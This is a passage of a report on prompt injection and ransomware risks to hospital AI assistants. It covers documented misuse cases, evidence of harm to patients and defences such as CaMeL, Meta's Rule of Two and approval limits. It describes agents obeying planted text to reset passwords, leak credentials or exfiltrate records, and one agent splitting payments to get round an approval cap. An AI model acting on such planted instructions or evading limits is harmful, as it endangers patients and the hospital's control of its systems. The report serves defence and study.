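The main example for the spread and encryption stages is a demonstration by Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. In it, an IT operations agent with too much access read text planted in a login record and then helped install ransomware. The text did not come from a web page, and giving the agent fewer permissions would have stopped the attack.

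The pharmacist's assistant would not help a ransomware gang much. It can't run programs or reset passwords, so its main use at the entry stage would be to email colleagues a malicious link. An agent in the hospital's IT department could do far more damage. If it searches the web for error messages and can reset staff passwords, a fake repair guide might get it to reset an account's password and send the new one to the attacker. The fake software documentation that Zscaler described targeted a similar kind of agent, although the aim was only to obtain $3.

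Nagaraja and Bahsi, whose healthcare assistant appeared at the start, list disrupting access as one of an attacker's three possible goals. They analyse only interference with treatment in detail, so they don't estimate how likely a shutdown is. They mention a simpler disruption, in which a malicious prompt makes a model generate text endlessly and overloads the system that handles requests. Staff would lose the assistant but keep access to the health record.

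### Criminals' own AI and the victim's AI

Reports about AI and ransomware often conflate criminals who use a model as their own tool with criminals who take control of a victim's model. Only taking control of a victim's model requires prompt injection, and most of the documented crimes involve the criminals' own tools.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the best-known case. A criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including some in health care and the emergency services. The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing.

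Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses and collected login details inside victims' networks. It disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and sorted the stolen data, which included medical records. It also analyzed victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Claude Code therefore took part in every stage except encryption. Instead of locking the files, the criminal threatened to publish the data. The model was following its own user's instructions throughout, and nobody had planted text for a victim's assistant to read, so even a hospital with no AI could have been a victim.

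Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how well they coordinate AI agents than for their technical skill.

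In mid-2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. However, according to McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, a person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied login details. CyberScoop reports that the database password came from an earlier break-in, and that Sysdig had not yet seen attacks on other victims.

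JADEPUFFER entered through a known flaw in the code of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Because Langflow is an AI tool, the case could easily be mistaken for an example of hijacked AI. Training a model to ignore planted text would not have helped, but a software update would have fixed the flaw.

So far, criminals seem to use AI mainly to do familiar things faster. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work recorded in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools data from almost a hundred contributors, involved uncommon techniques. Sophos (2026), a security company, describes an operator whose AI agents produced nearly 80 software modules and more than 70 ways of evading detection, reducing weeks of trial and error to days. The operator later deployed ransomware. Sophos points out that attackers still need a way in and have to move through the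 network.

Criminals have also hijacked a victim's AI. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. The criminal injected instructions into a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and the system revealed its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several companies' models.

The criminal used the stolen keys to continue the attack, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Other criminals used prompt injection to steal keys from companies running LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models.

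This is the best evidence that prompt injection can help real criminals obtain credentials. Anthropic does not describe a planted web page, a hospital or any encryption in these cases, so the cases cover only one stage of the attack in the table.

Intruders can also misuse a victim's AI after breaking in by other means. Unit 42 describes an intruder who used stolen cloud keys to take over a company's AI services and run later parts of the attack on the company's computing power. This could happen to a hospital even if its models resisted every planted instruction, because the intruder would be using them with valid keys.

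### The argument for a new route into hospitals

The case for expecting ransomware through planted web pages has four premises:

1. Hospitals connect agents to the web.
2. Some of these agents will obey planted text.
3. Some of them have access that would help an intruder.
4. Intruders will prefer this route to the ones they use now.

The first premise is probably true of some hospitals, but none of the adoption surveys counted agents that read the open web.

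The second premise has strong support from the experiments described earlier, although the best models obey rarely.

The third premise depends on what each agent is for. An intruder would gain little from a tool that drafts notes but could gain a lot from one that manages accounts. Bettelheim reports experts' concerns that agents with broad access could change passwords, and that an outsider could use injected prompts to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. Bettelheim gives no case of either. The premise also requires the same agent to read the attacker's page and have the useful access. A hospital might have dozens of agents with one of these features but none with both.

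The fourth premise is the weakest. Data on current attacks show that criminals already have several good ways in.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025) surveyed 292 IT and security leaders at healthcare organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims in all sectors. Sophos separates malicious emails, which typically carry harmful software, from phishing, which usually tricks people into giving away login details. Verizon's figures cover all kinds of healthcare data breaches, including those caused by staff mistakes, so its percentages are lower.

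| Way in | Health care ransomware, Sophos 2025 | Ransomware in all sectors, Sophos 2026 | All health care breaches, Verizon 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | 33% | 18% | 20% |
| Malicious email | 22% | 26% | Not listed separately |
| Phishing | Below 18% | 24% | 14% |
| Stolen credentials | 18% | 23% | 11% |

Sophos and Verizon disagree about whether software flaws are becoming a more common way in. Sophos found that, across all sectors, the share of ransomware attacks that began with a software flaw fell from 32% to 18% in a year. Verizon found that flaws had become the most common way into breached organisations, at 31%. Sophos relies on victims' own explanations and surveys only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which leaves out the largest hospital groups. But both sources show that criminals are succeeding with methods that work on almost any organisation.

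Criminals who want to get into a hospital now have little reason to rely on a planted page, because they have easier ways in. The page works only if the hospital has a suitable agent, the agent opens the page and the model obeys. Attacking an unpatched server requires none of that. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, doesn't completely stop attackers with stolen credentials either. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 97% of the victims whose attackers used stolen credentials already had it somewhere in the organisation.

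Criminals could use planted text even if they prefer other methods, as long as it is easy enough to try as well. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies in four days reused a method that had worked once, and sellers already offer injection tools on criminal forums. If thousands of hospitals used the same poorly protected agent, criminals could come to prefer one working page to many separate break-ins. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents US hospitals, predicts more attacks on flaws in AI software and more manipulation of AI, but it doesn't base this prediction on any hospital case.

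Replacing "prefer" with "sometimes use" makes the fourth premise believable but weakens the conclusion. The argument then supports the claim that some ransomware attacks may begin with planted text, but gives no reason to expect a large rise in attacks. If a gang could have entered through an unpatched server anyway, the hospital's agent changes the route but not the outcome. A web-reading agent with powerful access adds the most risk at a hospital that has already closed the usual routes.

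No public report traces a ransomware attack on a hospital to an instruction planted on a web page. The existing statistics would probably miss a few such attacks, since neither Sophos nor Verizon lists misled AI agents as a way attackers get in. If an agent revealed a password, an investigator might record it as an ordinary stolen credential. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, according to the AHA. If planted text had started 1% of them, that would have been four or five attacks, few enough to go unnoticed in the other categories.

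### What ransomware does to hospitals and patients

Ascension, one of the largest US hospital groups, detected a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024. Staff at many of its roughly 140 hospitals lost access to the electronic health record and went back to paper, and some hospitals diverted ambulances. The group took about five weeks to restore access everywhere. It later notified about 5.6 million people that the attack had affected their data.

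Ascension said the attackers got in after an employee downloaded a malicious file, believing it was legitimate. They did not need any AI, but an agent allowed to download and run files could make the same mistake as the employee. This makes the attack a useful comparison for a hospital deciding what its agents may do.

Most attacks do less damage. In Sophos's 2025 healthcare survey, 34% of attacks ended in encryption, down from 74% a year earlier. Victims stopped 53% before encryption, and in 12% the criminals demanded money without encrypting anything. About 58% of victims recovered within a week. The average recovery cost was $1.02 million, excluding any ransom. Only 36 organisations reported paying a ransom, and the median payment was $150,000.

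The trend towards less encryption may not last. Across all sectors, Sophos found that the encryption rate rose from 50% to 56% in 2026. Hospitals are also particularly vulnerable to attacks without encryption, because patients' records remain sensitive even when the hospital has good backups. In the healthcare survey, the rate of such attacks was the highest of any sector.

AJMC's *Emphasis on Cybersecurity in Medical Practices* (2026) cites a study that found that 44.4% of ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations from 2016 to 2021 disrupted care. Electronic systems went down in 41.7% of all attacks, while organisations cancelled scheduled care in 10.2% and diverted ambulances in 4.3%. The researchers could count only the disruption they found evidence of, so the true shares may be higher.

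In the 2023 working paper *Hacked to Pieces?*, three of those researchers, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, studied patient deaths. They matched known attacks with records from Medicare, the US insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They focused on patients already in hospital when an attack began. Ambulances were taking serious cases elsewhere, so patients who arrived later might have been less ill on average, and including them could have hidden the harm.

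About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay. Among those in a hospital during a ransomware attack, the figure rose to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

This is good evidence that attacks can kill, but the number is uncertain. The study compares groups of patients and can't identify which deaths an attack caused. Relatively few patients were in hospital at the start of an attack, so a small number of deaths has a large effect on the estimate. The estimate also leaves out younger patients with private insurance and people who died because an ambulance had to travel further, so the total could be well above 67 even if the estimate for Medicare patients is somewhat too high.

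Ransomware can also harm patients at neighbouring hospitals. A 2024 study from San Diego examined cardiac arrests at two hospitals near a health system that ransomware had shut down. Among patients whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then recovered afterwards. The study covered only a few dozen patients in one city, so the size of the fall could be partly chance. It still suggests that counting deaths only at the attacked hospital will miss some of the harm.

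Counts of stolen records have the opposite problem. The AHA reports more than 3,200 hacking incidents since 2020, affecting 574 million people. The US population is about 340 million, so the total must count many people more than once. It reflects how often criminals have taken patients' data, but is a poor measure of how many patients they have physically harmed.

### One supplier, many hospitals

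Ransomware can disrupt a hospital with excellent security by shutting down an outside service that it uses every day. When an attack shut down Change Healthcare, the computers at most hospitals still worked, but hospitals and pharmacies across the country had trouble billing insurers and checking patients' coverage. The company was involved in about 40% of US medical claims, according to AJMC. The attack also exposed data on about 192.7 million people.

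Other suppliers are more directly involved in patient care. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments because they could not get blood tests done as quickly as usual. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack was one factor in a patient's death.

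The AHA calls this spread of damage a "ransomware blast radius". Its main example from 2026 is the attack on Stryker, a maker of medical equipment. The pro-Iranian group Handala claimed responsibility, and the US Department of Justice says Iran's intelligence ministry controls the group. The attackers used destructive malware, and no ransom demand has been proven, but the case belongs with ransomware because of its effect on supplies. The AHA does not connect the attack with prompt injection.

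Hospitals depend on many of the same suppliers. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite a 2024 mapping of US hospitals which found that shared IT and a concentrated market make outages spread. Verizon found that other companies played a part in 32% of healthcare breaches, compared with 48% across all sectors.

A shared AI supplier would create a similar dependence. It might hold keys to the records of many hospitals, so one break-in could expose them all. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, a criminal reached the data of thousands of organisations through one supplier. Neither company supplied hospital assistants, but an assistant connected to many health records would offer criminals the same advantage.

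If the hospitals also use the same model with the same tools and standing instructions, a planted page that misleads one hospital's agent may mislead many others. Criminals would then have more reason to spend weeks perfecting the page than if they were targeting a single hospital. The fourth premise looks most plausible in this case.

The third problem is losing the assistant itself. If ransomware shut down a supplier of note-writing software, doctors would have to write their own notes, which is slower but possible. If the software also routed test results or managed prescriptions, losing it could delay treatment. The damage depends more on which tasks hospitals can no longer perform without the assistant than on how many hospitals use it.

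Sharing a supplier also has advantages. The supplier can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Sung Choi, a health informatics researcher quoted by AJMC, says most of the risk to patients lies in smaller, rural and poorly funded hospitals, which are least able to survive weeks without their systems. A large AI supplier can probably protect its servers better than these hospitals can protect theirs.

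A shared supplier may therefore reduce the number of successful attacks while making the worst one much bigger. For a supplier as widely used as Abridge, the most important question is whether a criminal who took over one customer's agent or one employee's account could reach other customers' records.

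## Limiting what a misled model can do

Training and detection make a hospital's assistant less likely to obey a planted instruction, but the hospital can assume that it sometimes will and design its systems to limit the damage. These defences mainly control what the assistant can access and where it can send information.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, plans its actions before it reads any text that might be hostile. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which combines two language models with an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. Suppose the pharmacist asks it to check the antifungal's label for an interaction with warfarin and tell the patient's doctor.

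1. **Planning.** A "privileged" model receives the pharmacist's request but no web pages. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the label, extract the interaction, look up the doctor and send a message.
2. **Reading.** The interpreter runs the plan. When it needs to get something out of a web page, it gives the page to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. That model returns the requested information, and the interpreter stores it as a variable. The page can't give the privileged model any instructions.
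3. **Tracking.** The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Separating the two models stops a planted page from adding a step to the plan, but the page can still change the data that a legitimate step uses. If the plan were to find the manufacturer's address on the page and send the manufacturer a question about this patient, an attacker could supply a false address. The plan would run as written and send the patient's details to a stranger. With the tags, a policy can block anything from the health record from being sent to an address that came from a web page.

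*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results with the paper's own tests of an undefended agent. Both sets of tests used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work.

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
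| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but failed nearly half of the ordinary tasks. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different teams and the 53.6% has a margin of error of about ten points. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a better one might write better plans.

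Bhagwatkar and colleagues advocate a simpler defence, in which a second model removes suspicious text from everything the tools return. It also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. However, the test used a fixed attack, and the researchers conclude that such benchmarks are too easy. Their filter has to recognise a planted instruction, whereas CaMeL needs only a record that the text came from outside.

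### What CaMeL costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that rewrote its text after seeing which versions worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Rewording an attack doesn't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct. PIGuard, which is a filter, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

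Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduce task completion by at most seven percentage points. The loss in completed tasks from this kind of protection may therefore be shrinking, although Ma also helped to develop ROPE.

Much of the lost capability comes from making the agent plan before it reads. The 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that most defences can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, if a guideline has moved to a new web address, an assistant with a fixed plan can't go there unless the plan allowed for the move.

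Tasks in which the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, such as doing everything on a to-do list, are also the ones that most need protection. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, Ma and colleagues' fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time for these tasks and 43% to 64% of the time when the request was more specific. A nurse who tells an assistant to "do whatever this referral letter asks" gives an attacker the best opportunity, and a system like CaMeL would have trouble planning for that request.

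CaMeL's policies also need careful writing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee where data will go, and recommends a purpose-built language. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as "every message outside the hospital needs a supervisor's approval first". Their extension checks the complete plan before anything runs and sends a faulty plan back for repair, though it may also reject some safe plans.

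### The Rule of Two

A hospital can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) to a product without rebuilding it. The rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must not act on its own. A person, or some other reliable check, has to supervise it.

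The Rule of Two resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property covers changing data as well as sending it out. If a planted page made the assistant delete warfarin from a patient's medication list, the Rule of Two would cover the attack but the trifecta would not, because no data would leave the hospital.

Meta also allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. The pharmacist's assistant could begin with web access and no health record, and find the antifungal's label. The software would then disable the web and messaging for the rest of the session before opening the medication list. A planted page might still distort the answer, but the assistant would have no way to send the list out. To search the web again, the pharmacist would start a new session with an empty context window. If the assistant saves notes between sessions, the hospital has to treat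 them as untrustworthy input, because they could carry a web page's instructions into a later session.

Meta says the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer and can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Six ways to build a narrower agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. Their designs require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

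| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | Distort the answer about that document |
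| Dual LLM | A model with tools makes the plan, and a model without tools reads | Distort the information extracted |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort the information the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the answer through any text that remains |

One of the researchers' two health care examples is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from the official leaflets, which they assume are trustworthy because the drug industry is heavily regulated. The model finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word. The chatbot therefore can't invent a dose, but a manipulated request could still make it skip a passage about who should not take the drug.

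In the other example, a chatbot collects a patient's symptoms and passes them to a database or a doctor. The researchers suggest recording the symptoms in a fixed form with no free text, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. This works only for symptoms that fit the form.

### Permissions, credentials and ways out

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests applying it by identifying the most serious action the agent could complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the original pharmacist's assistant, that action is sending a patient's whole record to a stranger. If the hospital's mail server rejects outside addresses, the most serious action the assistant could complete is much less harmful.

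**Credentials** should be short-lived and cover a single task. For example, the assistant could have permission to read one patient's medication list only until the pharmacist closes the question. OpenAI recommends keeping login details out of the context window, where a planted instruction could get the model to reveal them. It also warns that stopping an agent does not cancel the credentials it already has, so after an incident a hospital has to cancel those too.

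**Approved-site lists** limit which pages the assistant reads and which servers it contacts. Meta's example of a travel assistant is stricter and lets the agent open only addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones it wrote itself. This stops an agent from leaking patient data by adding it to a web address.

**Blocks on outgoing data** belong in the network, the mail server and the chat window, outside the model's control. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and calls instructions alone a weak defence. An instruction such as "never email patient data" is useful guidance for the model, but the mail server has to enforce it. The record system should likewise refuse requests it has not authorised, as the Australian Medicare case showed.

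These limits can weaken without anyone noticing. For example, an update may give a read-only tool the ability to edit records. OpenAI recommends keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them, and testing tools in combination as well as separately.

### Why approval often fails

All these schemes require a person to approve some actions. The evidence suggests that people do this well only when the requests are rare and easy to understand.

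In the largest experiment, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In everyday use, people approved 97% of permission requests, although most of those were probably harmless.

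Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than with their own files. Even so, a hospital can't rely on a safeguard that fails six times in seven. More encouragingly, Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, so people do seem to pay attention to larger, less frequent decisions.

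In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

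People who set rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve each action, by 20 percentage points. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group.

Case-by-case approval did best in Yan's study but very badly in Anthropic's, probably because Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, which described everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers saw long series of technical commands. Neither study involved clinicians. The most useful lesson for a hospital is to decide the clearest cases itself. If no pharmacist ever needs to email a medication list to an unknown address, the software should block the email rather than ask the pharmacist to approve it.

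*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the action would do. An approval request therefore needs to show the pharmacist the recipient, the patient and the full message, not just the name of a command or tool.

Approval also covers only the actions for which the software requests it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes tests in which an agent got round a payment limit every time by splitting the payment into small amounts, but never succeeded when the software also limited the total. A hospital that requires approval for exporting more than 50 records would need a similar limit on the total, or an agent could export records one at a time.

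Hospitals already know this problem from drug alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians can override more than 90% of the alerts in electronic health records. The results in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, from one specialist hospital, show how much the type of alert matters:

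| Type of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital used mandatory alerts and reminders for different problems, so the wording and strictness of the alerts don't explain the whole gap. But if an assistant adds a gentle reminder to every message, staff will probably learn to ignore it.

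### The pharmacist's assistant, rebuilt

The fictional hospital could combine these measures as follows.

| Part | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | One model reads everything and chooses each step | One model plans from the pharmacist's request alone |
| Reading | The same model | A second model, without tools, reads pages and letters and fills in a fixed form |
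| Web access | Any page | Approved sites, such as drug regulators and public health agencies |
| Health record | Whatever the account can open | One patient's medicines and relevant results, read-only, until the question is closed |
| Messages | Anyone | Colleagues in the staff directory, after the pharmacist approves the full text |
| Other ways out | Outside images, forms and addresses that the model writes | Blocked by the network and the chat window |
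| Memory | Notes from any session | No notes from web pages or outside documents |

When the pharmacist asks about warfarin and the antifungal, the software searches the approved sites using only the names of the two drugs. The reading model opens the official label and fills in the dose, any interaction with warfarin and any recommended monitoring. It also marks the passage that supports each entry. The software then opens the patient's medication list and shows the pharmacist the completed form beside the label's wording. If the patient's doctor needs to know, the assistant drafts a message for the pharmacist to approve.

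The pharmacist can therefore still get a current answer, compare it with the patient's medicines and contact the doctor. Writing to the patient's family doctor or an outside pharmacy requires a separate system. The assistant can't follow a link to an unlisted site or change its plan because of something it reads, so it would be poor at open-ended research. It would also cost more to build and run. CaMeL's 53.6% is a poor guide to how many questions the assistant would fail to answer, because a narrow, repeated task is easier to plan than AgentDojo's varied ones. Nobody has measured how a design like this performs in a hospital.

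| Attack | Result with the rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|
| A page orders it to email the medication list to a stranger | Blocked, because the reading model has no email tool and the mail server rejects the address |
| A page asks it to put patient data in a web address | Blocked, because no model can write an address |
| A page leaves an instruction for a later session | Blocked, because the assistant saves nothing from the page |
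| A page inserts misleading text in a message to the doctor | Possible, if the pharmacist approves the message |
| A page gives a false dose | Possible, if the page is on an approved site |
| A page gets the reading model to omit the bleeding warning | Possible, but the form would have an empty or contradictory entry |

Attacks labeled "blocked" are stopped only if the hospital has configured everything correctly. The last three attacks remain possible because they need no forbidden action. If someone alters an approved page to give the dose as 400 mg instead of 200 mg, the reading model will copy the number, and the software will correctly record that it came from that page. CaMeL's tags show a value's source, not whether it is true. Its policies check tool calls, but displaying an answer to the pharmacist doesn't need one, and no approval screen appears.

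Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a similar attack on a hypothetical assistant. An attacker hides an instruction in an outside resource, such as a medical knowledge base, and the model recommends a drug that the patient should not take. They divide the system into eight zones and treat data that crosses between zones as a possible attack path, but assume that data moving within a zone is secure. That assumption is unsafe for hospital records, which may contain letters from strangers. The rebuilt assistant's reading model therefore handles letters as well as web pages.

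The hospital still needs safeguards against a false dose, such as the separate prescription-checking software described earlier. The official label helps only if the pharmacist reads it, so the screen should show the relevant sentence and not just a link to a long document.

### Closed library, approved sites or open web

How much of the web a hospital's assistant needs depends on what staff ask it.

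A **closed library** suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether aspirin is safe with warfarin. The hospital can review every document, and few outsiders can add one. But someone has to keep it current. A library last updated in spring would contain nothing about an antifungal launched in autumn, and it might still recommend a medicine that a regulator has since recalled, which can hurt a patient as badly as advice planted by an attacker.

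A list of approved sites solves most of this problem, because regulators publish new labels and recalls on their own websites, and public health agencies publish outbreak notices on theirs. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggested that the loss in quality may be small. However, somebody has to respond quickly when a clinician asks for another site, or staff may turn to tools that the hospital has not approved.

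The case for the open web is strongest when official sources have little to report. On 30 December 2019, the outbreak-reporting service ProMED relayed online reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, six days before the World Health Organization published its first outbreak notice about it. A doctor who searched only official sites that week would have found nothing useful about the illness. Case reports may also describe rare side effects long before drug labels do. And more sources can help a model reject a false claim, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *MedMisBench*.

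However, Guerra and colleagues planted their invented claims in data voids, which are subjects with few official sources. The doctor looking for early reports of an outbreak therefore has to judge the sources, which an assistant can't yet do reliably.

These options can be combined. A sensible arrangement would limit the assistant connected to the health record to approved sites, and offer open web search in a separate tool with no patient data. An infection specialist could use that tool during an outbreak and check each source. A chatbot for patients should probably use a closed library, because no professional reads its answers before the patient does.

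### What health organisations recommend

Goh and colleagues offer the most complete framework specific to health care. Before a hospital starts using a model, developers document where its training data and underlying model came from, and the hospital's IT security staff verify this and test for hidden behaviour. A clinical governance committee assesses the model's medical reasoning. After working out what data the model can access, what it can do and how it might fail, the hospital begins with a narrow use.

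Once the model is in use, each request passes through up to four layers of protection:

1. The software confirms the user's identity and limits the number of requests.
2. It screens the input, including web pages and imported notes, for signs of an attack.
3. It checks that any tool call is within the model's permissions.
4. A clinician or administrator approves important actions, such as changing a record or making a referral.

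Under the framework, developers build the screening and output filters and share responsibility for the model's permissions with clinical governance. Hospital IT manages access, logs and alerts, and clinicians approve decisions that affect patients.

This division is the framework's most useful feature because it assigns responsibility for each safeguard. The framework's main weakness is that it calls human approval the most critical layer, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on how people approve requests. It should rely more on the permission check in the third layer, which isn't affected by fatigue. The framework also does little to prevent the model from giving a false dose. An answer that needs no tool skips both the permission check and the clinician's approval. It passes only through a final content filter, which seems unlikely to stop a plausible number. Goh and colleagues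 acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in real hospitals.

In *Report highlights LLM cybersecurity threats*, Morton reports similar advice from a group of radiologists. They want hospitals to start models in isolated environments, restrict access by job role and train staff regularly in security, much as radiologists train regularly in radiation protection.

More guidance was due by the end of 2026. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, reports that the Coalition for Health AI, a US non-profit that writes standards, brought together nearly 100 leaders from health systems, insurers and industry in August. They planned a risk assessment tool and a set of playbooks, and this guidance will be voluntary. The coalition formed the group largely in response to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so it may concentrate on criminals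 who use powerful AI rather than on planted web pages.

### What the law requires of hospitals and vendors

The main US, UK and EU rules on patient data predate web-reading assistants, but their general security duties still apply. The newer measures aimed at AI are mostly voluntary or take effect later.

| | Binding | Voluntary, proposed or phased in |
|---|---|---|
| United States | HIPAA's privacy and security rules; device law, if the assistant counts as a medical device | The 2025 proposal to strengthen HIPAA's security rule; the Coalition for Health AI's guidance |
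| United Kingdom | UK GDPR; NHS clinical safety standards in England | The government's 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security; National Cyber Security Centre advice |
| European Union | GDPR; medical device rules; national laws based on the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which start later than the rest of the Act |

In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires a hospital to analyse risks to electronic patient data, limit access to it and record activity in the systems that hold it. A vendor that handles the data for the hospital must sign a contract and meet the security rule itself. Each remains responsible for its own duties, so the vendor can't avoid them by blaming the hospital's settings. In January 2025 the US health department proposed more specific requirements, including multi-factor authentication, encryption and network segmentation.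 Vendors would also have to confirm their safeguards to hospitals in writing every year.

In England, two NHS standards divide responsibility for patient safety unusually clearly. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both must keep a hazard log and appoint a qualified clinician to oversee the work. The risk that a planted web page changes a dose belongs in both logs. The manufacturer would explain how the product limits that risk, and the hospital would assess the risk that remains once the product is connected to its own records and websites. UK GDPR also requires both to protect the data. The government's 2025 code addresses AI security more directly, but it is voluntary.

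In the **European Union**, the GDPR requires hospitals and the vendors that process data for them to use security appropriate to the risk. NIS2 requires the hospitals it covers to manage risks from their suppliers. The AI Act comes closest to addressing prompt injection. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and it requires organisations that use the systems to assign competent people to oversee them. An assistant sold to guide drug treatment could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but a general chatbot used by a pharmacist might not be. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

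None of these laws sets an acceptable attack success rate or requires a design like CaMeL, so hospitals and vendors must settle many of the details by contract. OpenAI's guide suggests a starting point for agents that run on a vendor's platform. The vendor secures the service, keeps customers' data separate and protects any credentials it stores, while the customer decides who can use the agent, which data it can access and which actions need approval. The guide also makes the deploying organisation responsible for the outcome, which benefits OpenAI as a seller of agents.

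A hospital's contract with the vendor of its AI assistant could require the vendor to give notice before adding a tool, provide logs quickly after an incident and share test results for the hospital's own configuration. The hospital also needs a way to cut off the assistant's access to records without waiting for the vendor, because a planted page may still be misleading other users while the two sides work out who is responsible.
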